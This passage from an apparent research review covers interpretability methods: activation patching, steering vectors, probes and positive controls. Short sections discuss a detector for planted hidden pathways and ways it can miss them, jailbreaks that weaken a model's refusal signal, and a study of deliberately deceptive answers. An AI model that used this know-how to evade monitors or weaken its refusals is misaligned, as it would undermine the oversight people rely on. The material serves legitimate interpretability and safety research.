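Tanyel and Ayvaz found many effects of that kind in six small unmodified models. They compared patching whole activations with patching directions learned by DAS at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region. At 4,300 of these, patching the learned direction changed the output, although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when they also patched another region. Holding attention at its original values removed 75% of the combined effect of the learned directions at these 4,300 combinations.

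One of their examples shows how attention can be responsible. The model reads a film review that includes "I cherished it" and then completes "This movie is". Patching the entire activation at "cherished" in layer 10 did have a small effect, moving the answer 9% as far as replacing the whole input, while patching only the learned direction moved it 86% as far. Holding the later attention patterns fixed removed 89% of the learned direction's effect. Patching the direction had increased the final token's attention to "cherished" more than the whole patch did.

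The effects at the 4,300 places were mostly small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not measure whether MLP neurons left their natural ranges, so some of these cases might still produce a high HPC. Even so, a detector limited to MLP neurons could miss much of the route.

### When later layers compensate

Clamping is itself an intervention, and later layers can respond to it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer from a language model caused another to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation after removing single attention heads, although it is imperfect and noisy, and it varies from head to head.

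*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three heads in GPT-2 small that help the model choose between two names. Removing all three lowers the logit difference by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss.

Compensation can make HPC too low. If clamping removes 3 from the logit difference and a later attention head restores 2, HPC measures a loss of only 1. Liu and Chen warn that compensation can also make HPC too high. This could happen, for example, if a later neuron would preserve the answer with the hidden pathway off, but only by going beyond its natural range. Clamping would prevent this, so HPC would be high even though the model could have reached the answer without the pathway. The benchmark would count this case as a genuine success, because later layers are free to respond when Liu and Chen switch a pathway off.

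Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent compensation comes from opposition that was there all along. They studied four models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that supplied about half of the support for the answer. They varied the signal *λ* in these neurons from 1, its normal value, to −1, its value for the opposite answer. The contribution of a later unit then followed

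*E*(*λ*) = own + *γλ*

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. A unit with negative *γ* works as a counterweight. As the signal gets weaker, so does the unit's opposition, and the answer partly recovers without any backup switching on.

Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths left out of the fit, with an *R*² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence for standing opposition on the true-or-false task, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test other tasks in these four models.

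Counterweights could cause HPC to understate or miss a pathway's effect. Suppose an edit activates a pathway that adds 3 to the logit difference, and also pushes a counterweight beyond its range, which subtracts 2. Clamping removes both effects, so the difference falls by only 1. If the counterweight had subtracted more than 3, clamping would increase the difference and the formula would set HPC to zero.

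This probably matters more for larger interventions. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the effect of patching one component depends on the state of the others, and that this dependence tends to grow with the distance between the original and patched activations. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the two prompts differ by one word, they patched attention heads from the correct run into the altered one and vice versa. The two procedures ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, but on a task with less similar prompts the correlation was 0.51. Patching between prompts that differ by one word may therefore cause little compensation, while steering at five times the usual strength or clamping many neurons at once could cause much more.

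Some interactions between heads are small even in a circuit with backup heads. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, intervened on two heads at once in GPT-2 small's circuit for choosing names, since patching one at a time generally can't reveal an interaction between them. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size.

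Gong and colleagues used a similar control to confirm that the backup heads caused the recovery. After removing the three main heads, they held the backups at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell sharply. A researcher could adapt this control for HPC by repeating the clamped run with later attention outputs held at their values from the edited run. Comparing the two losses would show how much attention had compensated for the clamping.

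### Independent tests

No independent test of HPC seems to have appeared since Liu and Chen published it in September 2026. They designed both the detector and the benchmark, and they estimated the natural ranges from the same prompt templates they used for the interventions. Ranges from more varied text would be wider for some neurons, which could make HPC miss cases it now detects.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested detectors that use a model's internal features to flag inputs that differ substantially from its training environment. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. These results suggest caution about HPC, but they aren't direct evidence because the detectors looked for unusual inputs rather than unusual interventions.

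A stronger test would use pathways planted by other researchers, including some that work through attention or at earlier token positions. The people running the detector would set its ranges and threshold using separate text, before learning which interventions relied on a planted pathway.

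## Testing whether later computation uses the altered state

An edit can keep every later neuron within its natural range and still only push the model towards one answer. To show that the edit changed a value the model computes with, a researcher needs a task in which that value has known consequences that depend on what comes next. Shih and colleagues trained language models on such a task.

### A bit with known consequences

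The model receives a starting state and a list of moves, and writes down the new state after each move. In one version of the task, the eight states behave like the symbols 1, *i*, *j* and *k* and their negatives. Each move multiplies the current state, from the left, by *i*, *j*, −*i* or −*j*. The rules include

*i·i* = −1, *j·j* = −1, *i·j* = *k*, *j·i* = −*k*

The symbol depends only on which moves the model has received, but the sign also depends on their order, so the model has to track the sign step by step. The model writes the sign as a separate token, and Shih and colleagues edited this bit.

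Suppose the model has just written that the state is *j*. The researcher changes the activation at the sign's token so that it encodes a minus, but leaves the text unchanged. If the model computes from the edited sign, it should continue from −*j*.

| Next move | Next state from *j* | Next state from −*j* |
|---|---|---|
| *i* | *k* (plus) | −*k* (minus) |
| *j* | −1 (minus) | 1 (plus) |

To build the edit, Shih and colleagues averaged the activations for each state and found 16 directions that separate the two signs. If μ(*s*) is the average for state *s*, the new activation is

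*ĥ* = *h* + Π(μ(−*s*) − μ(*s*))

where Π keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those directions. They call this subspace a register, after the small stores of data in a computer processor. They chose layer 12 on validation data and tested the edit on new cases.

The model's next sign matched the edited state in 80% of cases, and in 91% in a second version of the task with a different rule for the sign. After control edits along other directions, it matched in about 2%. This is far below 50% because the model continues from the original state, which always leads to the opposite sign. The controls used as many directions as the real edit, but 16 random directions out of 3,584 would capture only about a fifteenth of the difference's length. The random edits were therefore much smaller than the real one, unless Shih and colleagues rescaled them.

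Shih and colleagues got more convincing evidence by running the same tests on the original pretrained model and on one trained to write only the final answer. A probe could read the sign at the edited token perfectly in all three models, as expected, since the token is the sign. But only the model trained to write every state continued from the edited sign, while the other two scored at chance. The result also held for a second model, Mistral-7B, with agreement of 93% and 94% on the two versions.

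### Separating a changed state from a pushed answer

The move-swap control tests whether the edit merely pushes the model towards writing a minus, which would be enough to get the first row of the table right. It keeps the edited state but changes the next move from *i* to *j*, so that the correct sign becomes a plus. When the two moves lead to different signs, the share of answers that followed the actual move exceeded the share that followed the alternative by 0.57 in the first version and 0.68 in the second. Since there are only two signs, about 79% and 84% of answers followed the actual move.

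The edit might also have carried over a finished answer. The model receives the whole list of moves before it writes any states, so the activation at the sign's token could already contain the next sign. The conflicting-continuation control tests this by taking the edit from a single source prompt where the model had reached −*j* and the next move was *j*, which leads to a plus. In the target prompt, the next move is *i*, which leads to a minus. The model followed the target prompt's move in 80% of cases and the source prompt's continuation in 20%. In the second version, these figures were 90% and 10%.

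The edit would also pass both controls if it made the model reverse whatever sign it was about to write. Reversing the sign after a move gives the same result as reversing it before, because *m*·(−*s*) = −(*m·s*). A vector that favours one sign couldn't reverse whichever sign came next, so the later layers must still combine the edit with the move. Editing the symbol would be a stricter test, because changing *j* to *i* should reverse the next sign when the move is *i* but not when it is *j*.

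Shih and colleagues also looked for how the edited sign reaches the next prediction. In the first version, they masked a single attention link at layer 22, from the sign's token to the position that predicts the next sign. This removed 94% of the model's preference for the edited continuation over the original one. The model then chose between the two about evenly. If the edit had no effect, the model would have chosen the original almost every time, so some of the edit's influence must have travelled another way. In the second version, masking any single link removed at most 24% of the preference, and masking four links together removed 69%.

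In all these tests, the experimenters supplied the correct states up to the edited token. When the model wrote its own states, the next sign followed the edit in 66% of cases in the first version and 90% in the second. The first figure was just below the 70% pass mark the experimenters had set in advance. The final answer followed the edit in 72% of cases in the first version and 85% in the second. Once the model has written one altered state, it can compute the rest from the text, so the final answers add less evidence than they seem to. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that replacing a written intermediate value often changes the later steps and the final answer to match.

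### Function vectors

The steering vector that Shih and colleagues compared with their register edit was a function vector. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the method for tasks that a prompt demonstrates with examples, such as giving the opposite of a word:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct examples, and average each attention head's output at the last token.
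2. Run it on prompts with shuffled examples, so that the answers no longer match the questions. Replace one head's output with its average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
3. Add up the averages for the heads with the largest effects.

The researcher adds this sum, called the function vector, to the residual stream at one layer. In GPT-J, adding it raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts with no examples. Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector triggers a procedure in the later layers instead of performing the task itself, partly because it stopped working when they added it late in the network.

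Later results support part of this account. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compared 12 tasks in six models and found that function vectors worked best on tasks the model could already do without examples, which suggests that the vectors redirect existing abilities. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that vectors taken from French or multiple-choice prompts often lost much of their effect on open-ended English prompts. Function vectors therefore seem to depend on the format of their examples as well as the task.

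For the state-tracking task, Shih and colleagues computed the vector from the model's own written states, because vectors from demonstration prompts transferred poorly. They kept the five heads that most raised the probability of the correct next sign and multiplied the result by eight. This vector produced the desired next state in 64.3% of held-out cases, with only 5.7–13.4% of its energy in the register.

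That share is small, but a random vector would have only about 0.4% of its energy there. Because the function vector was also more than twice as long as the register edit, it moved the activation about 0.56 times as far in the register edit's direction as the edit did. The function vector may therefore have worked partly by changing the register. Removing this component and steering with the rest would show whether the vector works without it.

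From any state in this version of the task, two of the four moves lead to a plus and two to a minus. The success rate is therefore also less impressive, because a vector that always pushed towards the same sign would be right half the time if the moves were balanced. The function vector's score is about midway between that 50% and the register edit's 80%. Applying the move-swap control to the function vector would show how much of its effect is a fixed push. Besides later conversion into the register's format, Shih and colleagues leave open the possibility that the vector acted through a different register or a representation spread over many activations.

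### Steering at many times the natural size

Shih and colleagues then asked whether function vectors recreate the activation that a model naturally has when it performs a task. They had Qwen2.5-7B put verbs into the past tense and Llama-3.1-8B translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt had ten examples, either correct or shuffled. They edited the activation at the last token of the shuffled prompts, at layer 7 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama.

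They measured how much each edit increased the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the activation with the one from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every layer after it. This includes the last layer, so it amounts to copying the correct prompt's prediction. The reference therefore provides a scale for comparing the edits, but we learn little from it about how the model does the task.

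| Edit | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector for the other task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

A score of 1 means the same gain as the reference. The natural activation produced less than 2% of the reference gain, as did the function vector when its length matched the natural difference between the two prompts. The vector was effective at working strength, where it was 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, the translation vector improved past-tense answers more than the past-tense vector did, so the effect was not specific to the task. In Llama, only the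 vector for the matching task clearly helped.

These results show that successful steering didn't reproduce the natural activation at the edited layer. They are weaker evidence that the model has no natural task state for the vector to match. The heads that supplied the vectors are in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, well after the edits. In an ordinary run, those heads have not yet written anything to the last token at layer 7 or 8, which could explain why the natural difference there is so small and why patching it has so little effect. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the task state might form later, sit at another token, or be spread over several activations.

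They tested for conversion by adding a vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting task state, its effect should have survived the subtraction. In 14 cases covering four language tasks, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late, at about layers 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen and 18 to 25 of 32 in Llama. This counts against early conversion in those tasks, but they did not repeat the test on the state-tracking model.

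In another experiment, the prompt assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels, and the experimenters then swapped the labels. Without steering, Qwen followed the assignment in 93% of pairs and Llama in 70%. Swapping the labels did not reverse the effect of steering, so the vector was not a general signal for "the correct answer".

### Readable at one token, used at another

The sign in the state-tracking task was readable in models that didn't use it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) shows that a value can also be readable at two tokens of the same prompt even when the model uses it at only one.

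Shalev Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". To answer, the model has to identify the country, which the prompt doesn't name. Shalev Merin then replaced activations after layers 8, 12 and 16 with those from a prompt about a city in another country, and counted how often the model named the other country's capital.

| Token | Country readable | Answer changed, whole activation replaced | Answer changed, only the country's directions replaced |
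|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the city's name | 94–96% | 85% | 79% |
| Last token of the prompt | 92–100% from layer 12 | 0% | 0% |

Someone with only a probe would have no reason to prefer one token over the other. Patching at the prompt's last token had no effect through layer 20. It always changed the answer at layer 24, but by then the model had already computed the capital. As a check, Shalev Merin swapped in cities from the same country, which left the answer unchanged.

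A value can also be readable because the activation contains traces of the words in the prompt. Shalev Merin demonstrated this with minimal pairs (prompts that differ in a single token), using ten versions of an arithmetic question that differed only in the last digit of one number. Subtracting the average activation from each version's activation removes everything the versions share, and a probe trained on what remains can test whether the digit left a trace at the prompt's last token.

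This probe identified the digit with an average accuracy of 79–88% in three of four models and 92–97% in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, was 12–27% accurate when guessing would give 10%, and no more than 52% accurate after training on 45,000 questions. A probe's failure to find a value is therefore poor evidence that the value is absent.

A probe's success does not show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a park with 43 red benches, and the minimal-pair probe could read both the number and the colour almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. Similarly, a probe that recovers the sum of two numbers may be calculating it from traces of those numbers rather than reading a sum the model has computed.

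The same traces can distort an intervention. In another experiment, the model had to find *a* from two equations, such as *b* = 3 + 2 and *a* = 1 + *b*, and answer without writing *b*. Replacing the activations along the directions associated with *b* with those from another prompt, just before the answer, produced the other prompt's answer in 35% of pairs. This fell to 3% after Shalev Merin removed the directions' overlap with the copied digits and the answer, so most of the original effect could have come from those other values.

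### Null results need a positive control

The edit that produced the 3% result may have been too weak to show a larger effect even if the model uses *b* at that token, because removing the overlap also removed about half or more of the directions for *b*.

Shalev Merin tested this possibility in small transformers trained to compute a value and use it eight tokens later without ever writing it. In one model, replacing the activations along that value's directions changed the answer in 97% of pairs. After the overlap between those directions and the copied inputs was removed, the edit did no better than a random one, even though the model certainly used the value.

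A null result is therefore informative only alongside a positive control, an edit of the same kind that works when the model does use the value. Shalev Merin argues that the control should match the test in signal strength and in the distance between the edit and the output. The experiment with cities had a good control, because the edit that had no effect at the end of the prompt worked in 79% of pairs at the city's name. Replacing the whole activation at the end of the prompt also had no effect, and that test doesn't depend on finding the right directions.

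When the control fails, the experimenter should treat the result as missing. Ouro-1.4B is a language model that passes its activations through the same layers four times. Shalev Merin edited an intermediate sum after the first pass and saw no effect. But the control, editing the answer itself at that point, worked in only 0.9% of pairs because the later passes undid the change, so the test could not show whether the model used the sum.

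Experiments that erase information need a similar check. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes an attempt to remove a single bit from a model's activations. A probe at layer 24 could still recover the bit afterwards with 91–100% accuracy, so even if the model's behaviour had not changed, it might still have been using the bit. The paper therefore draws no causal conclusion.

For the two-step arithmetic, Shalev Merin avoided the problem of weak edits by replacing whole activations. Suppose the second step is 1 + 5 = 6 in the target prompt and 2 + 4 = 6 in the source prompt. If the model carried *b* forward as a separate value, a patch would combine the target's 1 with the source's 4 and produce 5, which neither prompt gives. Replacing all five tokens between the equation for *b* and the token before the answer, at every layer, produced this kind of combined answer in only 0.2–0.3% of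 pairs. In the positive control, the same replacement at the token for one of the original numbers produced it in 88–90%.

Pairs with equal answers can't show whether the model carried a finished answer forward, because the patch would replace one 6 with another. So Shalev Merin repeated the test with pairs whose answers differed, and the patch produced the source's answer in about 8% of them. The model might have been carrying a weak form of the answer, or copies of the numbers needed to compute it. Together, the two tests support a narrower conclusion than the first null result suggests on its own.

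The same standard applies to Shih and colleagues' one-layer patch. They showed that a very large edit at that site could change the answer, but they did not show that a natural-sized edit could. Repeating the patch at successive layers would provide a positive control if the patch began to work after the heads that produce the function vector had written their outputs.

### Choosing what comes after the edit

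The move-swap control is one case of a more general test. Suppose an edit is meant to change a state from *s* to *s̃*, and *f*ₖ(*s*) is the correct output when operation *k* follows state *s*. Each explanation of the edit then makes its own prediction:

- If the model uses the new state, the output is *f*ₖ(*s̃*), which changes with *k*.
- If the model ignores the edit, the output is *f*ₖ(*s*).
- If the edit pushes towards one answer, the output is the same for every *k*.
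- If the edit carries over a finished answer, the output is the one from the source run.

The researcher should choose operations for which these predictions differ, and write the predictions down before running the test. With an ordinary patch, the first and last predictions are often the same, because the source run's answer is also the correct answer for the new state.

In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) designed an experiment to separate them. They built a small language model in which one module has information about who holds each object and another has information about where each person is. The model needs both to answer where the football is. In the target prompt, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is in the hospital. In the source prompt, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

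He and Wu replaced the first module's message with the one from the source prompt. If the second module did not use this message, the model would answer "room". If the message carried a finished answer, the model would answer "kitchen". If the message named Bill and the second module looked him up, the model would answer "hospital". The model gave the third kind of answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without the patch.

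Accuracy, cutting the connection between modules, and an ordinary patch all failed to distinguish two models that differed only in their training data. The three-answer test showed that one model passed on finished answers and the other combined facts. These results were unusually easy to interpret because the models were small and built so that messages could travel by only one route.

The test would also strengthen the result on capitals. The prompt asks for a capital before it names the city, so the activation at the city's name might already encode "Tokyo" instead of "Japan". Shalev Merin varied the cities but always asked for the capital. If the edit changes the encoded country to Japan, it should also lead to "yen" when the question asks for the currency and "Japanese" when it asks for the language.

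Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, turn this idea into a distance between activations. They save an activation before choosing what will follow, try many later operations, such as comparing, inverting or updating the stored information, and record the model's output distribution for each one. The distance between two activations *h* and *ĥ* is the average difference between their outputs:

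*D*(*h*, *ĥ*) = average over *k* of JS(*σ*ₖ(*h*), *σ*ₖ(*ĥ*))

Here *σ*ₖ(*h*) is the output distribution when operation *k* follows *h*, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Two activations that produce the same answer now can still be far apart by this measure if they respond differently to later operations. A researcher could use it to compare an edited activation with one that occurs naturally in the intended state. A small distance would show only that the two behave alike under the operations in the set.

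The method works best when the correct output of every operation is known. Shih and colleagues could not repeat their full test on past tenses or translation, because those tasks have no explicit state with a known rule for updating it. For a trait such as rudeness, a researcher could still vary the later questions, but would have to decide in advance what output to expect from a ruder model for each one.

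## When internal and behavioural effects agree and when they come apart

Suppose a researcher edits the activation at "key" to make it plural, then measures a validation probe's score for grammatical number at a later layer and the logit difference between "are" and "is". Either measurement can change without the other, so there are four possible results.

| Effects found | Explanations that remain | Tests that separate them |
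|---|---|---|
| Internal and behavioural | The internal change causes the new answer, or the edit causes both separately | Repeat the edit while holding the internal variable at its original value |
| Internal only | The model doesn't use the variable for this answer, later layers cancel the change, the edit is too weak or at the wrong layer, or the output measure is too coarse | Run a positive control, try other layers and strengths, and record logits as well as written answers |
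| Behavioural only | The edit promotes certain words, it works through another variable, or the probe misses the change | Change the question so that the intended variable calls for different words, and test the probe on patches with known effects |
| Neither | The edit is too weak, its direction is wrong, or the model doesn't represent the property at that site | Patch the whole activation, then train a new probe at the site |

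An effect counts as present if it is clearly larger than the effects of random edits of the same length. It counts as absent only if the confidence interval rules out any change large enough to matter, since a noisy measurement can miss a real effect. The internal measurement should come from a later layer than the edit.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured both the internal and behavioural effects of the same edits. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and split its activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13.0% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6.1%,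 although it changed the probe's reading about five times as much.

Some of this contrast comes from how Tiwari and colleagues chose the features. The first group had to rank high for its influence on the answer, so its larger effect there is expected. When they ranked features on half of the data and tested on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. Random features flipped only 1.0%, but most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any one prompt, so removing random ones hardly changes the activation. The experiment still shows that the edit with the larger effect on a probe can have the smaller effect on behaviour.

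### A readable variable that did not control choices

People tend to take more risks after a paper loss, such as a fall in the price of shares they haven't sold, than after a loss they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested whether Gemma 3 4B represents this distinction and uses it when choosing a bet. They used 756 matched pairs of prompts, each with a settled and an unsettled version, and took the difference between the average layer-18 activations for the two versions as a direction. On new pairs, the settled version scored higher along this direction in 75–93% of cases, depending on the set of prompts.

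The model had to choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and rate its appetite for risk from 1 to 5. Across all prompts, wagers were 84 francs larger on average for each standard deviation increase in the score. But after Walsh and Barkett accounted for differences such as the topic and the amounts involved, the increase fell to 5 francs, which was not statistically significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in score was almost uncorrelated with the difference in wager (0.072) or in risk rating (0.001).

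They then added the direction at the last token on 648 prompts.

| Steering strength | Average change in wager (francs) | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | 0 |
| +50 | +7.24 | 0 |
| +100 | +15.24 | 0 |
| +150 | +12.80 | 0 |

Pushing towards "settled" and pushing towards "on paper" both raised the average wager slightly, so the direction gave no useful control over the bets. Walsh and Barkett think the direction tracks the meaning of the prompt but doesn't affect which number is chosen. They argue that the edit wasn't simply too weak, because even a weak edit should have opposite effects at opposite signs. This argument holds only if the effects are larger than the noise, and the averages have no confidence intervals.

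The positive control was also weak. It prompted Gemma to label each outcome as settled or on paper. Steering at +100 raised the share labelled "settled" from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering at −100 lowered it to 12.0%. Without steering, only 52% of the labels were correct, so the model could barely do the task. The control also used a slightly different direction, and some of its prompts contained the instructions twice. The null result is therefore good evidence about this edit at this layer and token, but weak evidence that Gemma's behaviour doesn't depend on whether an outcome is settled.

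A written wager is also a coarse measurement. If the model's most likely answer is 100 francs, an edit could lower its probability from 90% to 60% without changing what the model writes. Because Walsh and Barkett did not probe later layers during steering, their result could belong in either the "internal only" or the "neither" row.

A null result can be misleading in other ways. *The Truth Was Never Gone* also describes a steering experiment on a bit that a linear probe could read perfectly. The model gave no truthful answers before steering in the condition tested, so the experiment could only have detected an increase. One fixed push might also have helped on some questions and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. To check this, the experimenters tried a version that chose the sign of the push from the correct answer to each question.

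The layer where probes are most accurate may not be the best layer for steering. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) reports that steering usually worked best at an earlier layer, although one of the models was an exception. According to the paper, this is because a probe needs the information to be fully formed, whereas steering needs later layers that can still act on it. Walsh and Barkett list a search over layers 14 to 22 as future work.

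*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) may help predict whether an intervention will have only an internal effect or neither an internal nor a behavioural one. It distinguishes concepts that are absent from a layer, those that are present but not aligned with the output, and those that are aligned with it. Difference-of-averages steering worked for the aligned concepts. The paper concludes that no steering method can work while a concept is absent, but this is too strong if success means only a changed answer, because an edit can directly make a word more likely in the output.

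### Readable before causal?

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked whether models come to use a variable later in training than probes can first read it. The experiment covered six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training and on four kinds of task. For each combination, Xun trained a probe, measured how well the model's own answer scores separated right from wrong, and steered along the probe's direction. The steering effect was

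*z* = (*e* − μ)/σ

where *e* is the average change in the answer score, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the changes from random edits of the same length at the same site.

In every model, the probes were almost perfect from the first checkpoint, at step 1,000. The answer scores improved much more slowly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, their AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.909 by the end of training. Steering had no clear effect (|*z*| < 2) in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it moved the answer in the wrong direction.

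About two of the 48 results would pass this threshold by chance, so five is only a modest excess, but the harmful ones cluster early in training, which is harder to dismiss. The one helpful effect disappeared by the next checkpoint. Steering didn't work reliably even at the end of training, so the results show that the variables were readable but didn't become causal under this edit, not that they would have become causal later. Xun's two preregistered tests for a consistent onset time were inconclusive, and a smaller replication on OLMo-2 counted as weak under rules fixed in advance.

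The edit may also have been too small. At strength 1, it changed the 12-billion-parameter model's answer score by only about 0.002 at the last checkpoint. By then, the typical size of the natural activation along the probe's direction had grown from 0.038 to 2.16, so the same edit had gone from about 26 times the natural size to less than half of it. Xun reports flat responses at all tested strengths, but scaling the edit to the natural difference between the two answers at each checkpoint would make the comparison over time fairer.

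Xun also divides the steering effect by the natural size along the direction, and reports that this ratio stays below 0.11% in the larger models at the end of training. The ratio divides a change in answer score by a length in activation space, so it doesn't measure what share of the variable the model uses, and it can fall just because the natural size grows. The near-perfect probes at step 1,000 may have been picking up traces of the prompt's wording, as Shalev Merin's minimal-pair probes did.

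### Refusal without a judgement of harm

Chat models often refuse harmful requests, but Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found separate internal signals for harmfulness and refusal. A refusal signal is therefore not necessarily a judgement that the request is harmful. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn.

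The informative cases were the harmful requests the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused. Zhao and colleagues found that the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests at the last token of the request, but those for other accepted requests at the last token of the prompt. Refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the first of these tokens and other refused requests at the second. The first token therefore seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

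A companion post, also titled *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, considers the objection that the second token might carry a mistaken judgement of harm, which causes the mistaken refusal. Clustering alone can't rule this out, so the researchers steered models with a harmfulness direction taken from the first token and a refusal direction taken from the second. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one made models refuse harmless requests.

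To separate the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions, Zhao and colleagues changed the question so that a judgement of harm called for agreement instead of refusal. The prompt described a user who wanted to make a cake, asked whether this could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. In their example, the unedited model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

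The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing because the same direction produced refusals to ordinary requests and "Certainly" here, which a fixed push towards words of refusal could not do. The result for the refusal direction is less clear. "No" is itself a typical word of refusal, so the direction could have produced it whatever the model judged. On a prompt about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No", which looks more like a push towards a word than an unchanged judgement. Asking for "A" or "B", with the letters swapped between prompts, would remove this problem. A validation probe for harmfulness at a later layer would provide a separate check.

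Some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from the harmfulness signal. It was 75% accurate on requests that used persuasion to jailbreak Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

A behavioural effect can also come from amplifying whatever answer the model already prefers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a steering vector built to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. On questions the model mostly gets right, such a vector would seem to favour correctness. Reporting results separately by which answer was more probable before the edit would reveal the difference.

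### Measuring coupling

When an edit has both internal and behavioural effects, the next step is to measure how closely they change together. For each prompt, let Δ*I* be the change in a later validation probe's log-odds and Δ*B* the change in the logit difference, both relative to the unedited run. The researcher can compare Δ*I* and Δ*B* across points on a path, edit strengths, and prompts.

Along a path, it is better to compare the changes from one point to the next than the totals so far. Suppose the totals at five points are

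- Δ*I*: 0, 3, 6, 6, 6
- Δ*B*: 0, 0, 0, 3, 6

The total internal and behavioural effects have a correlation of 0.56 because both rise. But the internal effect rises only in the first two steps and the behavioural effect only in the last two, so the correlation between their increases at each step is −1. The model might still be using the internal variable, with a threshold that delays the change in the answer.

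Comparing edits of different strengths has a similar weakness, because a stronger edit usually increases both the internal and the behavioural effect. Comparing prompts at one fixed strength avoids this problem. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steered models towards different levels of risk-taking and found that a probe's score rose with the target level. At every level, the score was also higher for risky choices than for safe ones. The second pattern is more informative, but a more attractive gamble could have raised both the score and the chance of taking it. Subtracting each prompt's unedited values would help remove that influence.

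The relationship can also reverse as steering gets stronger. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) describes adding the vector for a broad mathematical concept while each of two models wrote about a narrower one. The experimenters then gave each model its finished text without steering and measured how strongly its activations expressed the broad concept. At low strengths, this measurement did not change. At a strength of 2, it was below its original value in both models, although the vector should have raised it. A single correlation over all strengths would hide this reversal. Measuring without steering keeps the added vector itself out of the result, but the result then reflects the text the model wrote rather than its state while writing.

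A large disturbance to the activations can change both a probe's output and the model's answer, even if it has nothing to do with the concept. Random edits of the same length should therefore provide a baseline for the correlation between internal and behavioural effects, as well as for the size of each effect.

One random direction is not enough as a baseline for a learned direction. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a single random direction lowered the measured rate of social content by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The learned direction had much larger effects, but the paper acknowledges that one random direction can't represent all the others. *Don't Ask* (2026) uses 20 random directions and ranks the effect of each probe's direction among theirs. A direction no better than random would rank first only about once in 21 tries.

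### Holding the internal variable fixed

Even a perfect correlation doesn't show that the internal change causes the new answer. Suppose an edit has two parts. For each unit of strength, one part raises the probe's score by 2 without affecting the answer, and the other raises the logit of "are" by 1.5 without affecting the probe. The two effects would be perfectly correlated, but neither would cause the other. The same caution applies to the matching geometries that Wurgaft and colleagues found, and to Canby and colleagues' finding that more reliable edits changed the verb more often.

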